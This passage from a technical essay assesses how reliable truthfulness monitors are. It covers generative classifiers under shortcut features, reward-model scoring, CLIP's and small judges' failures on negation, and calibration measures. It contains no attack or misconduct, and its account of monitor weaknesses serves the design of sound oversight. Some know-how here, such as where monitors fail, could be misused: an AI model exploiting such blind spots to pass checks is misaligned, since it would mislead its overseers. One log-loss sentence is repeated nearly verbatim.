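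| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Which group the comment mentions | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better on the shifted data in every task, and by a very large margin on Waterbirds. The last row, CivilComments, matters most for a truthfulness monitor because it is the only text task. On it, the generative classifier scored 8 points higher than standard training on the worst group but almost 11 points lower on ordinary comments. It would make about 202 mistakes in 1,000 ordinary comments, compared with 94 for standard training.

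One simpler remedy also did fairly well on text. Discriminative training that drew equally from toxic and non-toxic comments reached 58.1% accuracy on the worst group and kept 90.1% on ordinary data. The same remedy came within a percentage point of the generative classifier on blond men in CelebA, but it did not help on Waterbirds.

Li and colleagues then asked what produced the advantage. On CivilComments they trained three language models with the same architecture and size, and changed only what the models had to predict:

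- The model that predicted just the label got 91.4% on ordinary data and 35.7% on the worst group.
- The model that predicted the comment and then the label got 91.7% and 35.4%.
- The generative classifier, which predicted the comment given the label, got 79.8% and 61.4%.

So learning to predict text did not help by itself. It helped only when the label came first. (The architecture mattered a great deal too. The standard classifier in the table is a different kind of transformer, and it scored 53.3% on the worst group where the label-only model here scored 35.7%.)

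Nearly all monitors start from a pretrained model, and pretraining might remove the problem. Li and colleagues tested this once, on CelebA, with a discriminative network pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It did better than one trained from scratch but still much worse than the generative classifier. They didn't repeat the test with a pretrained language model, so the question remains open for text.

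A generative classifier can be accurate without being a good generator. It only needs to give an image a higher probability under the right label than under the wrong one, and both probabilities can be tiny. Early in training, the CelebA model already classified with 90% accuracy, though its pictures still had obvious flaws.

### When the real feature is reliable

To find out when each approach works better, Li and colleagues made artificial data with a label y of +1 or −1. The real feature equals y plus random noise with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.15, this feature is enough to classify every example correctly. The shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of cases and −yB in the other 10%, where B sets how conspicuous it is. Another 1,024 features are pure noise.

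The discriminative method was logistic regression. When some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin on either side, and it will use the shortcut and the noise to widen that margin. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, which describes each class by its average and assumes that both classes scatter in the same way. When the features are uncorrelated within a class, it gives each one a weight of

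(difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

With plenty of data and σ = 0.15, the real feature gets a weight of 2/0.15², or about 89. If B is 1, the shortcut's class averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The real feature's weight is twenty times as large. If σ rises to 0.6, the real feature's weight drops to 2/0.36, or about 5.6, which is only 1.25 times the shortcut's.

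The experimental results were consistent with this. At σ = 0.15, the generative method and logistic regression were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

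Which method did better also depended on the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, logistic regression overfitted, and the generative method did better on both ordinary and shifted data. With very little noise, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary data and the generative method did better on shifted data, as in CelebA and CivilComments.

Truth may not be a reliable feature in this sense. The wording of a toxic comment is often strong evidence that it is toxic, but a true and a false version of a refund rule may differ only in a single number. A generative classifier adds up log-probabilities over every word of the reply, so slight differences in style between the true and false training texts could easily outweigh the effect of that number. None of the five benchmarks contains a task like this.

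### Scores read from text probabilities

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a case in which staying close to the text makes shortcuts worse. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can rank them or train a generator on the scores. There are two common ways to get a score for an answer a to a question q from the same language model:

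r(q,a) = u · h(q,a)

r(q,a) = β ln [p(a|q) / p₀(a|q)]

In the first formula, h is the list of numbers that represents the question and answer inside the model, and u is the set of learned weights in the scalar scorer's linear layer. In the second, p is the model's probability for the answer after training, p₀ is its probability before training, and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs of better and worse answers, so they differed only in where the score was read from.

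Earlier work found that scores from text probabilities generalize worse. One proposed explanation was premise 1, that the model can only raise the score of correct answers by making them more probable, so it has to learn to produce them as well as check them. Razin and colleagues proved that this explanation fails.

The proof constructs a new model from the untrained model p₀. For each question, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaves the incorrect answers unchanged, and then divides all the probabilities by a constant Z so that they add up to 1. Correct answers now score δ − β ln Z and incorrect ones −β ln Z. Every correct answer therefore scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, which makes the new model a perfect verifier. Z is at least 1, so the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that factor is 10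 and the untrained model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the perfect verifier will find one at most ten times in a billion.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the linear-layer version picked the valid route 98.0% of the time and the text-probability version 99.3%. When asked to produce routes, the text-probability version found no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

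This fits with the Is-It-Valid inequality, which shows that a good generator can serve as a good classifier. The converse doesn't hold.

### Same meaning, different words

Razin and colleagues traced the weakness of text-probability scores to their dependence on specific words. Suppose training raises the probability of "yes" after "The answer is". The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so others must fall, possibly including that of "certainly", which would lower the score of an answer with the same meaning. A linear layer doesn't have this problem, because a training step affects another answer's score according to how similar the two answers' internal representations are, and these tend to reflect meaning.

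In a small experiment, researchers trained models to prefer replies such as "A truthful reply is yes" to replies such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the models on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The linear-layer models ranked every pair correctly, while the text-probability models got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

Results were less extreme on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on preferences between chat answers, and separately on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. They also tested a yes/no token readout. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, at picking the better of two answers. Guessing would score 50%.

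| Trained on | Tested on | Linear layer | Yes/no token | Text probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations of these | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths solutions | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Solutions from another maths dataset | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

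Text probabilities did worse when the wording changed, and on the second maths dataset they were hardly better than chance. But after training on chat, they did clearly better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

The yes/no readout behaved much like the linear layer, although Zhang and colleagues call it generative. Reading the verdict from the model's representation of the whole answer protected a scorer against rewording, whether the verdict came through a separate layer or through the word "Yes".

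### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

So far the linear layer looks like a good choice for a monitor. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, compared it with another model they call generative. The generative model reads a question, two answers and an instruction to choose the better one, then predicts the token "A" or "B". They trained both from the same language models on the same 400,000 preferences.

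On new examples from the same collection, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer 69.3% of the time with a linear layer and 66.8% with the A/B token. On RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar chat, safety and reasoning questions, the A/B token did better, with 80.0% against 74.1% for the linear layer. The 3-billion-parameter version showed the same reversal, with the linear layer ahead by 68.3% to 65.3% on the new examples and the A/B token ahead by 78.8% to 72.8% on RewardBench.

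Wang and colleagues suggest that the linear layer learns too easily from its labels and overfits, while the A/B task's longer and more varied input makes it harder and makes the model generalize. That may be right, but the A/B model also receives both answers together, while the linear layer scores each one alone, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Better regularization also raised the larger linear-layer model's RewardBench score to 77.4%, though it lowered the smaller one's.

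The two objectives are closer than their names suggest. Let d be the difference between the A/B model's raw scores for the right and the wrong token. If the model chooses only between these two tokens, its ordinary loss is −log σ(d), which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues' final model, GRAM, uses label smoothing, which tells the model to put a small share ε of its probability on the wrong token. This changes the loss to

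−log σ(d) + εd

GRAM uses ε = 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and training stops pushing it towards certainty. GRAM also first learns, without preference labels, to write pairs of answers. With both changes, the larger model reached 70.4% on familiar data and 85.1% on RewardBench.

### Three meanings of "generative"

These results appear to conflict only because "generative" has a different meaning in each paper. Li and colleagues' classifier compares the probability of a text under each label, p(x|y). Razin and colleagues' text-probability score compares the probability of an answer before and after training, with no label in the formula. Wang and colleagues' model predicts a verdict from the text, p(y|x), as any discriminative classifier does.

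The tests differ just as much. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the inputs look familiar but a correlation breaks. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning. RewardBench changes both the questions and the kinds of answers to compare. A scorer can pass one test and fail another, as the text-probability scores did, so "robust to distribution shift" is too vague to guide the choice of a monitor.

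An instruction-tuned judge is not a generative classifier. It reads a reply and then predicts whether it is correct, so it doesn't have to predict the whole reply under each label. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't support using such a judge. The closest model in their experiments, which predicted the comment first and the label last, relied on the shortcut as heavily as the purely discriminative model did. They also describe the way language models now handle reasoning tasks as discriminative, because the model predicts an answer from a context. To turn a language model into a generative classifier for truth, a developer would have to retrain it with the label in front of each claim.

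A judge may still generalize better than a scalar scorer, as Wang and colleagues' model did on RewardBench. But most evidence on reward models concerns which answer people prefer, and people can prefer an answer for its style alone.

For premise 2, this means that a monitor learns about truth from true/false labels only where the training data contain no easier way to predict them. Developers can check for an easier way with the method of Poliak and colleagues. The airline, for example, could train a second copy of its monitor without the refund rules in the input. If that copy still separates most supported replies from unsupported ones, the replies alone are enough to predict most of the labels, so a high test score for the full monitor is weak evidence that it compares replies with the rules.

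## Why contrastive models miss negation

Suppose an airline uses a generator to describe passengers' photographs of damaged luggage and a contrastive model to check each description against its photograph. If a suitcase has a broken wheel, the contrastive model should pass "The suitcase has a broken wheel" and block "The suitcase has no broken wheel". But contrastive models tend to give both sentences almost the same score, partly because of their training objective and partly because of the captions people write.

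### What the score measures

The best-known contrastive model is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), which has one encoder for images and another for text. For an image x, the contrastive loss is the negative log of the share that the right caption t takes among all the captions in the batch:

−log [exp(s(x,t)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x,tⱼ)/τ)]

This loss is called InfoNCE, and it comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018).

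To find the best possible score, consider where the captions come from. The right one comes from p(t|x), the captions people write for this image, and the others come from p(t), captions in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the right one is

[p(tᵢ|x)/p(tᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(tⱼ|x)/p(tⱼ)]

The loss is lowest when the model's shares equal these probabilities, so exp(s/τ) must be proportional to the ratio p(t|x)/p(t). *OODBench* (2026) writes out the result for images and captions:

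s*(x,t) = τ log [p(t|x)/p(t)] + b(x)

The term b(x) can be any function of the image alone, because it cancels out when the model compares captions. Adding more captions to the batch doesn't change this optimum.

The ratio measures how much more often people write a caption for this image than for images in general. Suppose "a cute puppy" makes up one in 1,000 of all captions but one in 20 captions for photos of small dogs. The ratio is 50, so the caption gets a high score even when the dog in the photo is an adult and the caption is false. "There is no elephant in this picture" is true of the same photo, but people rarely write it, and no more often for photos of dogs than for other images. Its ratio is about 1, and the log of 1 is 0. So even a perfectly trained model can score a false caption higher than a true one.

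Denials are especially hard for contrastive models because people tend to deny things that somebody might have expected. For example, the caption "no dogs allowed" mostly goes with photos of signs, and many of those signs show a dog.

Still, a perfectly trained model would separate "a dog" from "no dog" on an ordinary photo of a dog, because people write the first far more often for such photos, but real models don't reliably separate the two.

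### A batch of four

A batch of four photos might have the captions "a dog on a beach", "a bowl of soup", "a red bus in the rain" and "two women playing tennis". If s/τ for the dog photo is 10 with the right caption and 2 with each of the others, the right caption's share is 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁸), or about 0.999, and the loss is about 0.001. A text encoder that ignores the word "no" can reach this loss because none of the captions contains that word.

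If we replace the tennis caption with "a beach with no dog", the encoder that skips "no" gives this caption a score of about 10 as well. The correct caption's share drops to about a half, and the loss rises to about 0.69, nearly 700 times what it was. Training would push the two captions apart, but only because the claim and its denial were in the same batch.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that even very large training batches rarely contain two captions with the same content where one denies what the other states. A model can therefore reach a low loss by a shortcut, treating each caption as a bag of words, a collection with no order or grammar.

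Image captions rarely contain negation, since people have little reason to mention what a picture doesn't show. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted negation words in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many public versions of CLIP. They found them in 2.91 million of 414 million captions, or 0.70%. Many of these negations have nothing to do with what the picture shows. For example, one caption for a picture of ribs says that the cook will not fail with this technique, and another is about how to change a car battery without losing settings.

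### One threshold for a claim and its denial

Suppose the luggage monitor scores "The suitcase has a broken wheel" at 0.27 and its denial at 0.26. A veto threshold of 0.25 passes both, and a threshold of 0.28 blocks both. A threshold of 0.265 would separate the two for this photograph, but a darker photograph might get scores of 0.22 and 0.21, and the monitor would then block both descriptions. Whenever a claim and its denial fall on the same side of the threshold, the monitor gets exactly one of them right, so its accuracy on such pairs is no better than chance.

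The offset b(x) can add to the problem because the loss above lets it differ between photographs, so a score of 0.27 may not mean the same thing for two different photographs. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) makes the related point that InfoNCE teaches a model the ratio only up to a constant factor.

CLIP avoids some of this because it trains in both directions, matching captions to images and images to captions. According to *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024), the best score under this two-way loss has a single constant for all pairs. In a yes/no version of the loss, the model classifies each pair as matched or mismatched, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that the constant is then the log of the odds that a training pair matches. Both versions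 make a fixed threshold more meaningful, but the score being thresholded still measures association.

In the luggage example, the true description scores slightly higher than the false one, so the monitor could still rank them correctly. CLIP often fails even at this easier task. Park and colleagues gave it photographs of faces with pairs of captions, such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and the same caption with "not" added. Across 40 attributes, its accuracy averaged 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among 1,000 object categories, the same model is right 73.4% of the time.

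### NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, NegBench, in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. It has 79,239 examples in 18 variations and covers photographs, videos and chest X-rays. For each picture, they listed the objects present and absent objects that often appear alongside them. They then wrote sentences from templates and, for most of the tests, had a language model reword the sentences.

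NegBench has two main tasks. In the first, retrieval, the model searches a collection for a picture that fits a query such as "a beach with no people", and succeeds if the right picture is among its top five results. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, CLIP succeeded for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of captions with a negation added. The drop is fairly small, probably because the rest of the caption still identifies the picture. On artificial pairs of images that differ in a single object, the drop reached 23 points for one model.

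The second task is multiple choice, with one correct description of a picture and three wrong ones. On VOC2007, another set of photographs, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the correct description described what was in the picture, but 3% when it described only what was missing.

Guessing would score 25%, so CLIP must have been drawn to wrong answers. In one question, for example, the picture shows a motorbike and no person. The correct answer is "There is no person in this image", and one of the wrong answers is "This image does not feature a motorbike". A model that ignores the negations will match the motorbike sentence to the picture and reject the correct answer because it mentions a person. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose sentences denying something plainly in the picture.

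Larger models did no better in the main results, which compare versions with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. Newer models did no better either, including SigLIP, which trains with a yes/no loss. An appendix table gives different totals, in which the effect of size is mixed and no version comes close to being reliable. The largest model scores 32% on COCO and the smallest 24%, but on the artificial images the largest scores 37% and the smallest 45%.

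For the X-rays, the researchers first had models choose between two conditions, such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis". They then had the models choose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and its negation. Accuracy dropped by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and by 33.2% for CONCH, a model built for microscope images of tissue.

If missing denials cause the failure, adding them to the training data should help. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 30 million artificial captions that mention missing objects, which raised its multiple-choice score on COCO from 39.2% to 47.3%. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions from the same source lowered the original score to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated captions. Adding training questions that set a correct caption against three close but wrong ones raised the score further, to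 54.4%. This fits the batch example, where a denial had an effect because it competed with the claim.

The paper reports the largest multiple-choice gain as 28% in the abstract and 40% in the introduction. The abstract is correct, since the largest gain was 27.6 percentage points, from 28.6% to 56.2%, for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle word order. No gain reached 40 points, though CLIP's scores on photographs and videos rose by about 40% relative to their starting values.

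The abstract also reports a 10% improvement in retrieval with negated queries, but most of that has little to do with negation. CLIP's score rose from 48.0% to 57.8%, and fine-tuning on the ordinary captions alone raised it to 54.5%.

### Documents that differ by a negation

Search engines match questions with documents using similar two-encoder models, which turn the question and the document into separate lists of numbers and compare the lists. A developer could use one to check whether a source supports a reply.

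*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) presents 2,556 pairs of documents that differ only in a negation and the few words around it. In one pair, the first document says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that this happened throughout both countries. Paid workers wrote two questions for each pair, each answered by only one of the documents. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both questions.

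Random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs. A model that misses the negation does worse, because it ranks the same document first for both questions. None of the two-encoder models scored above 12%. Cross-encoders, which read the question and the document together and return a relevance score, did better, and the best reached 50.6%. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly the same scores for the old models and added results for newer ones. The table combines results from both papers.

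| How the model reads the texts | Model | Parameters | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | RocketQA v2, two-encoder version | 85 million | 7.8% |
| Separately | multi-qa-mpnet, best two-encoder model of 2023 | 110 million | 11.1% |
| Separately | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | not public | 22.6% |
| Separately | GritLM-7B | 7 billion | 39.0% |
| Together | RocketQA v2, cross-encoder version | 85 million | 22.4% |
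| Together | RankLlama | 7 billion | 31.6% |
| Together | MonoT5-3B, best cross-encoder of 2023 | 2.85 billion | 50.6% |
| Together | jina-reranker-v2 | 278 million | 65.2% |
| Together, as a prompt | GPT-4o | not public | 70.1% |
| Together, as a prompt | o3-mini | not public | 77.3% |

The last two, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are general language models prompted to rank the documents. GPT-4o reached 76.9% when the prompt included five worked examples. Some of the remaining errors involved more than negation. For example, both models failed on a pair that required knowing whether an informal exhibition counts as an officially organized event.

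### Separate encoding and training data

The two versions of RocketQA v2 give the cleanest comparison in the table because they have the same number of parameters and the same main source of training data. The cross-encoder, which reads the question and document together, gets nearly three times as many pairs right as the two-encoder version. A two-encoder model has to reduce a document of about 113 words to a single vector without access to the question, so documents that differ in only a few words get almost identical vectors. A cross-encoder can pick out the words that matter to the question.

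Reading the texts together isn't enough, though. The cross-encoder version of RocketQA v2 is still slightly below chance, and RankLlama does much worse than jina-reranker-v2 despite having 25 times as many parameters. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the Jina model trained on more or better examples of negation, but its training data aren't public. In the original study, Weller and colleagues noticed that cross-encoders trained on natural language inference generally did better than those trained on search queries, which contain few negations. (Inference data has its own problem, since classifiers can learn from it that "no" signals a contradiction.)

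Fine-tuning helps separate the two causes. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained several models on NevIR's training set of only 948 pairs. A two-encoder model improved to about 50% and a cross-encoder to about 75%, so both had lacked examples, but a large gap remained between them. They also tested the models on questions that exclude something, such as which flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands. Only the cross-encoder improved on these too. They tested just one cross-encoder on such questions after fine-tuning, so others might behave differently.

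CLIP's trouble with negation is a reason to avoid monitors that encode the claim and the evidence separately, especially ones trained on data with few denials. It doesn't count against discriminative monitors in general. Cross-encoders are also discriminative, since they learn to predict whether a document is relevant, but they encode the two texts together.

Results from images support the same conclusion. Alhamoud and colleagues report that LLaVA, a generative model that answers questions about pictures, did much better than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions. LLaVA uses a CLIP image encoder, so the encoder evidently preserves enough information about the picture for this task. But LLaVA's language model was trained on far more negated text than CLIP was, so LLaVA's advantage could come from the data, from processing the picture and the text together, or from both.

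### Repairs to CLIP

*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) changes the loss so that correct captions compete with false denials, such as "no dog" for a photo of a dog, which it adds to the batch as wrong captions. It counts captions that truthfully say something is absent from the picture as correct, and a further term keeps them apart from the ordinary captions.

Xu then compared several repaired models on two tests where guessing would score 50%. In CC-Neg, the model chooses between a true caption and a false denial. In NegRefCOCOg, it reads a true caption with a negation, such as a description of a person without a hat, and chooses between two parts of a photograph. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest CLIP model.

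| Model | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 |
| CoN-CLIP, trained on false denials | 99.7 | 55.2 |
| NegationCLIP, trained on true denials | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Omni-NegCLIP, trained on both | 99.6 | 64.6 |

Near-perfect scores on CC-Neg are weak evidence that a model understands negation. Every negated caption in that test is false, so a model can pass by rejecting anything that contains "no" or "not". Park and colleagues, who built NegationCLIP, criticize the test for this reason. CoN-CLIP seems to have learned a similar shortcut, since it gives nearly all negated captions the same position in its embedding space, regardless of what is negated. When Sammani and colleagues used it to search for a kitchen with no fridge, it returned pictures of a toilet. Omni-NegCLIP is less affected by this problem, but it scores only 7 points higher than the original CLIP on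 NegRefCOCOg.

Retrieval scores can also overstate how much a fix helps. Many pictures may fit "a kitchen with no person in sight", but the benchmark counts only one of them as correct. Sammani and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, check whether each model's first result lacked the object the query excluded and fitted the rest of the query. The first result passed both checks for 40.3% of NegBench queries with the original CLIP, 43.8% with the version that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned, and 53.1% with NegCLIP.

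NegCLIP's lead comes almost entirely from finding pictures that better match the non-negated part of the query. Among its results that matched that part, about 86% also lacked the object the query excluded, compared with 85% for the original CLIP. Since most pictures lack any given object, a model can get many of these queries right without processing the negation.

Sammani and colleagues also tested whether CLIP already represents negation internally. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using the text encoder's internal activations. By the fourth layer, its accuracy was at least 99% in all three CLIP models they tested. This shows that the encoder encodes the presence of negation, but not that it identifies what is being negated, because the classifier could succeed just by detecting words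 like "no".

The classifier's weights define a direction, w, which the researchers scaled to length 1. At every layer, they moved the activations h a little way along it:

h → (1 − α)h + α‖h‖w

The factor ‖h‖ makes the change proportional to the length of h, and α = 0.13 worked best. On 900 simple queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", the share of correct first results rose from 44.9% to 54.3%. The version of CLIP fine-tuned on about 12 million image–text pairs scored 53.1%. So CLIP already encodes some of what it needs for negation, but its similarity score makes too little use of it. The gain is modest, and larger values of α made the results worse.

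Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, also left CLIP's weights unchanged. They trained one add-on to estimate what a caption denies and another to set a penalty λ. When the caption contains a negation, the new score is

s(image, caption) − λ · s(image, denied content)

where the penalty applies only if the second similarity is positive. For "a beach with no dog", a picture of a dog on a beach should thus lose points for the dog. This method scored 96.6% on CC-Neg, which supplied its training data, but only 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions, where guessing would score 25%. CoN-CLIP scored 99.7% and 25.7% on the same tests.

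None of these repairs makes CLIP safe for vetoing negated claims. They work best on the kinds of sentences used in their training, and the tests involve choosing between options, which is easier than vetoing claims with one threshold for every image.

### Language-model judges and "not"

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) found in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* that small generative judges can also miss negation, even though these models process the claim and the evidence together and were trained on text with plenty of negation.

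They started from existing tests in which a model decides whether a text contains a hallucination, meaning content that contradicts the facts or the given source. They had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into each text to reverse the correct verdict. For instance, this made a true statement about a football club false and a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen true. They kept only the texts that GPT-4o approved in three further runs, then checked all 1,950 by hand.

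The table shows accuracy, in percent, on the three tasks from HaluEval, one of these tests. The correct verdict is "hallucinated" half the time, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | Answers, original | Answers, negated | Dialogue, original | Dialogue, negated | Summaries, original | Summaries, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.3 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
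| Llama-3-8B | 76.5 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 45.0 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 | 52.0 | 70.5 | 51.0 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 27.8 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 46.8 |

Llama-3-8B performed best on the original texts but dropped to about chance on the negated ones. Llama-2-7B had the least room to drop because it was already near chance on two of the three tasks.

Unlike CLIP, which tends to ignore "not", these judges tended to treat it as a sign of hallucination. Of the 600 negated texts that were true, Mistral-7B accepted only 39, though it correctly rejected 578 of the 600 false ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 186 and rejected 422. If the airline used Mistral-7B for a veto, the model might block "Refunds are not available after 30 days" even when that is the company's rule.

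Some of this bias may come from the test. Adding "not" to a wrong answer can make it true without making it a good answer. If somebody asks who wrote a book, a judge could reasonably object to "It was not Dickens" even if it is true. But this problem wouldn't explain the similar results on summaries and sentences from biographies, which don't answer a question.

Having the judges write out their reasoning gave no consistent improvement. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 50.7% on the negated HaluEval texts, whether or not it explained its verdicts. Qwen3-4B improved from 42.0% to 53.3%, which is still barely better than guessing. Seo and colleagues also edited negated facts into Llama-3's stored knowledge. This helped slightly on negated texts but made the model worse on some of the original ones.

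All four judges are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models are now available. The NevIR results suggest that size and reasoning help, since o3-mini got 77% of the pairs right and Llama-3.1 with about 8 billion parameters got 30%. Seo and colleagues didn't test larger judges. Their dataset would be a poor test of GPT-4o because it contains only texts whose labels GPT-4o had already agreed with.

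## Whether a monitor's score can be read as a probability

Premise 3, that a developer can read a monitor's score as a probability and use it to set a veto threshold, holds only if the monitor is calibrated. For example, about nine in ten of the replies that score 0.9 must be true. A monitor can score true replies higher than false ones and still be poorly calibrated.

### Calibration and ranking

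The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort N scored claims into bins by score, often ten of them. In each bin, take the gap between the average score and the share of claims that are true. Then average the gaps, giving each bin m a weight in proportion to its number of claims, nₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |share true in bin m − average score in bin m|

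A separate measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a monitor ranks true claims above false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and a monitor that always returns 0.5 gets 0.25.

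Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are true and three monitors score them all.

| Monitor | Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for every claim | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.6 for the true claims, 0.5 for the false ones | 0.42 | 1 | 0.178 |
| C | 0.9 for 80 claims (72 of them true), 0.4 for 20 claims (8 of them true) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Monitor A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell false claims from true ones. Monitor B ranks every true claim above every false one, yet vetoing claims that score below 0.9 would block them all. A threshold of 0.55 would make no mistakes, but a developer would need labelled claims to find it. Only monitor C works with a threshold of 0.9 without adjustment.

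A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is useful. In an extreme case reported in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), training a model only to reduce its calibration error brought its ECE close to zero but lowered its accuracy to 25%, the level expected from random guessing.

### What the training loss rewards

Whether scores come out calibrated depends mostly on the loss. Suppose that 70% of the claims that look a certain way to the monitor are true. If the monitor gives all of them the score p, its average cross-entropy loss is

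−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

If a monitor gives a score of p to claims that are true 70% of the time, its average log loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). The slope of this is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 1.39 at a score of 0.99. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if the true probability always gives the lowest average, as it does for log loss and the Brier score. The absolute difference between score and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because its average here is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Training on it would push the monitor's score towards 1 for claims that are false 30% of the time.

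*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general link between calibration and loss. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its loss. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss. Training should find such an easy improvement if the model can tell how confident it is.

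The guarantee covers only data like the training data, and a large network can also memorize its training labels and become too confident about new claims. This doesn't always happen. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained classifiers from two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks that included natural language inference, and found that they were calibrated on new examples of the same kind. On unfamiliar kinds of data, label smoothing, which discourages certainty, helped calibrate them.

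Cross-entropy isn't unique to discriminative monitors, though. A yes/no token readout can be trained with the same loss, and every base language model (one that has only been pretrained) is trained with it.

### An offset for every question

The Bradley–Terry loss behaves differently, because it depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question. Training therefore leaves open an amount c(x) added to every score for a question x, and this amount can differ from question to question (much like the offset in contrastive scores). For example, a scorer might produce these values for two questions to an airline's chatbot:

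| Question | Score of the correct answer | Score of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 3 | 1 |
| Baggage | −1 | −3 |

Both pairs have a gap of 2, so each has a loss of about 0.13. The scorer picks the correct answer to each question, which is enough for best-of-N selection. But no threshold passes both correct answers and blocks both false ones, because the false answer about refunds scores higher than the correct one about baggage. This offset makes flagging less reliable, because flagging compares replies across questions.

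The gap between two scores can be read as a probability. A gap of 2 corresponds to σ(2), or an 88% chance that the first answer is better than the second, though both may still be false.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to use such scores when a reliable but resource-intensive check is available, such as running a program against hidden tests. If a developer knew how the scores for a question are distributed and how likely an answer with a given score is to pass the check, the most efficient way to find a correct answer would be to check only candidates whose chance of passing exceeded a certain threshold. In practice, the relationship between score and chance of passing is unknown and varies between questions, so a calibration rule fitted to many questions at once may not transfer.

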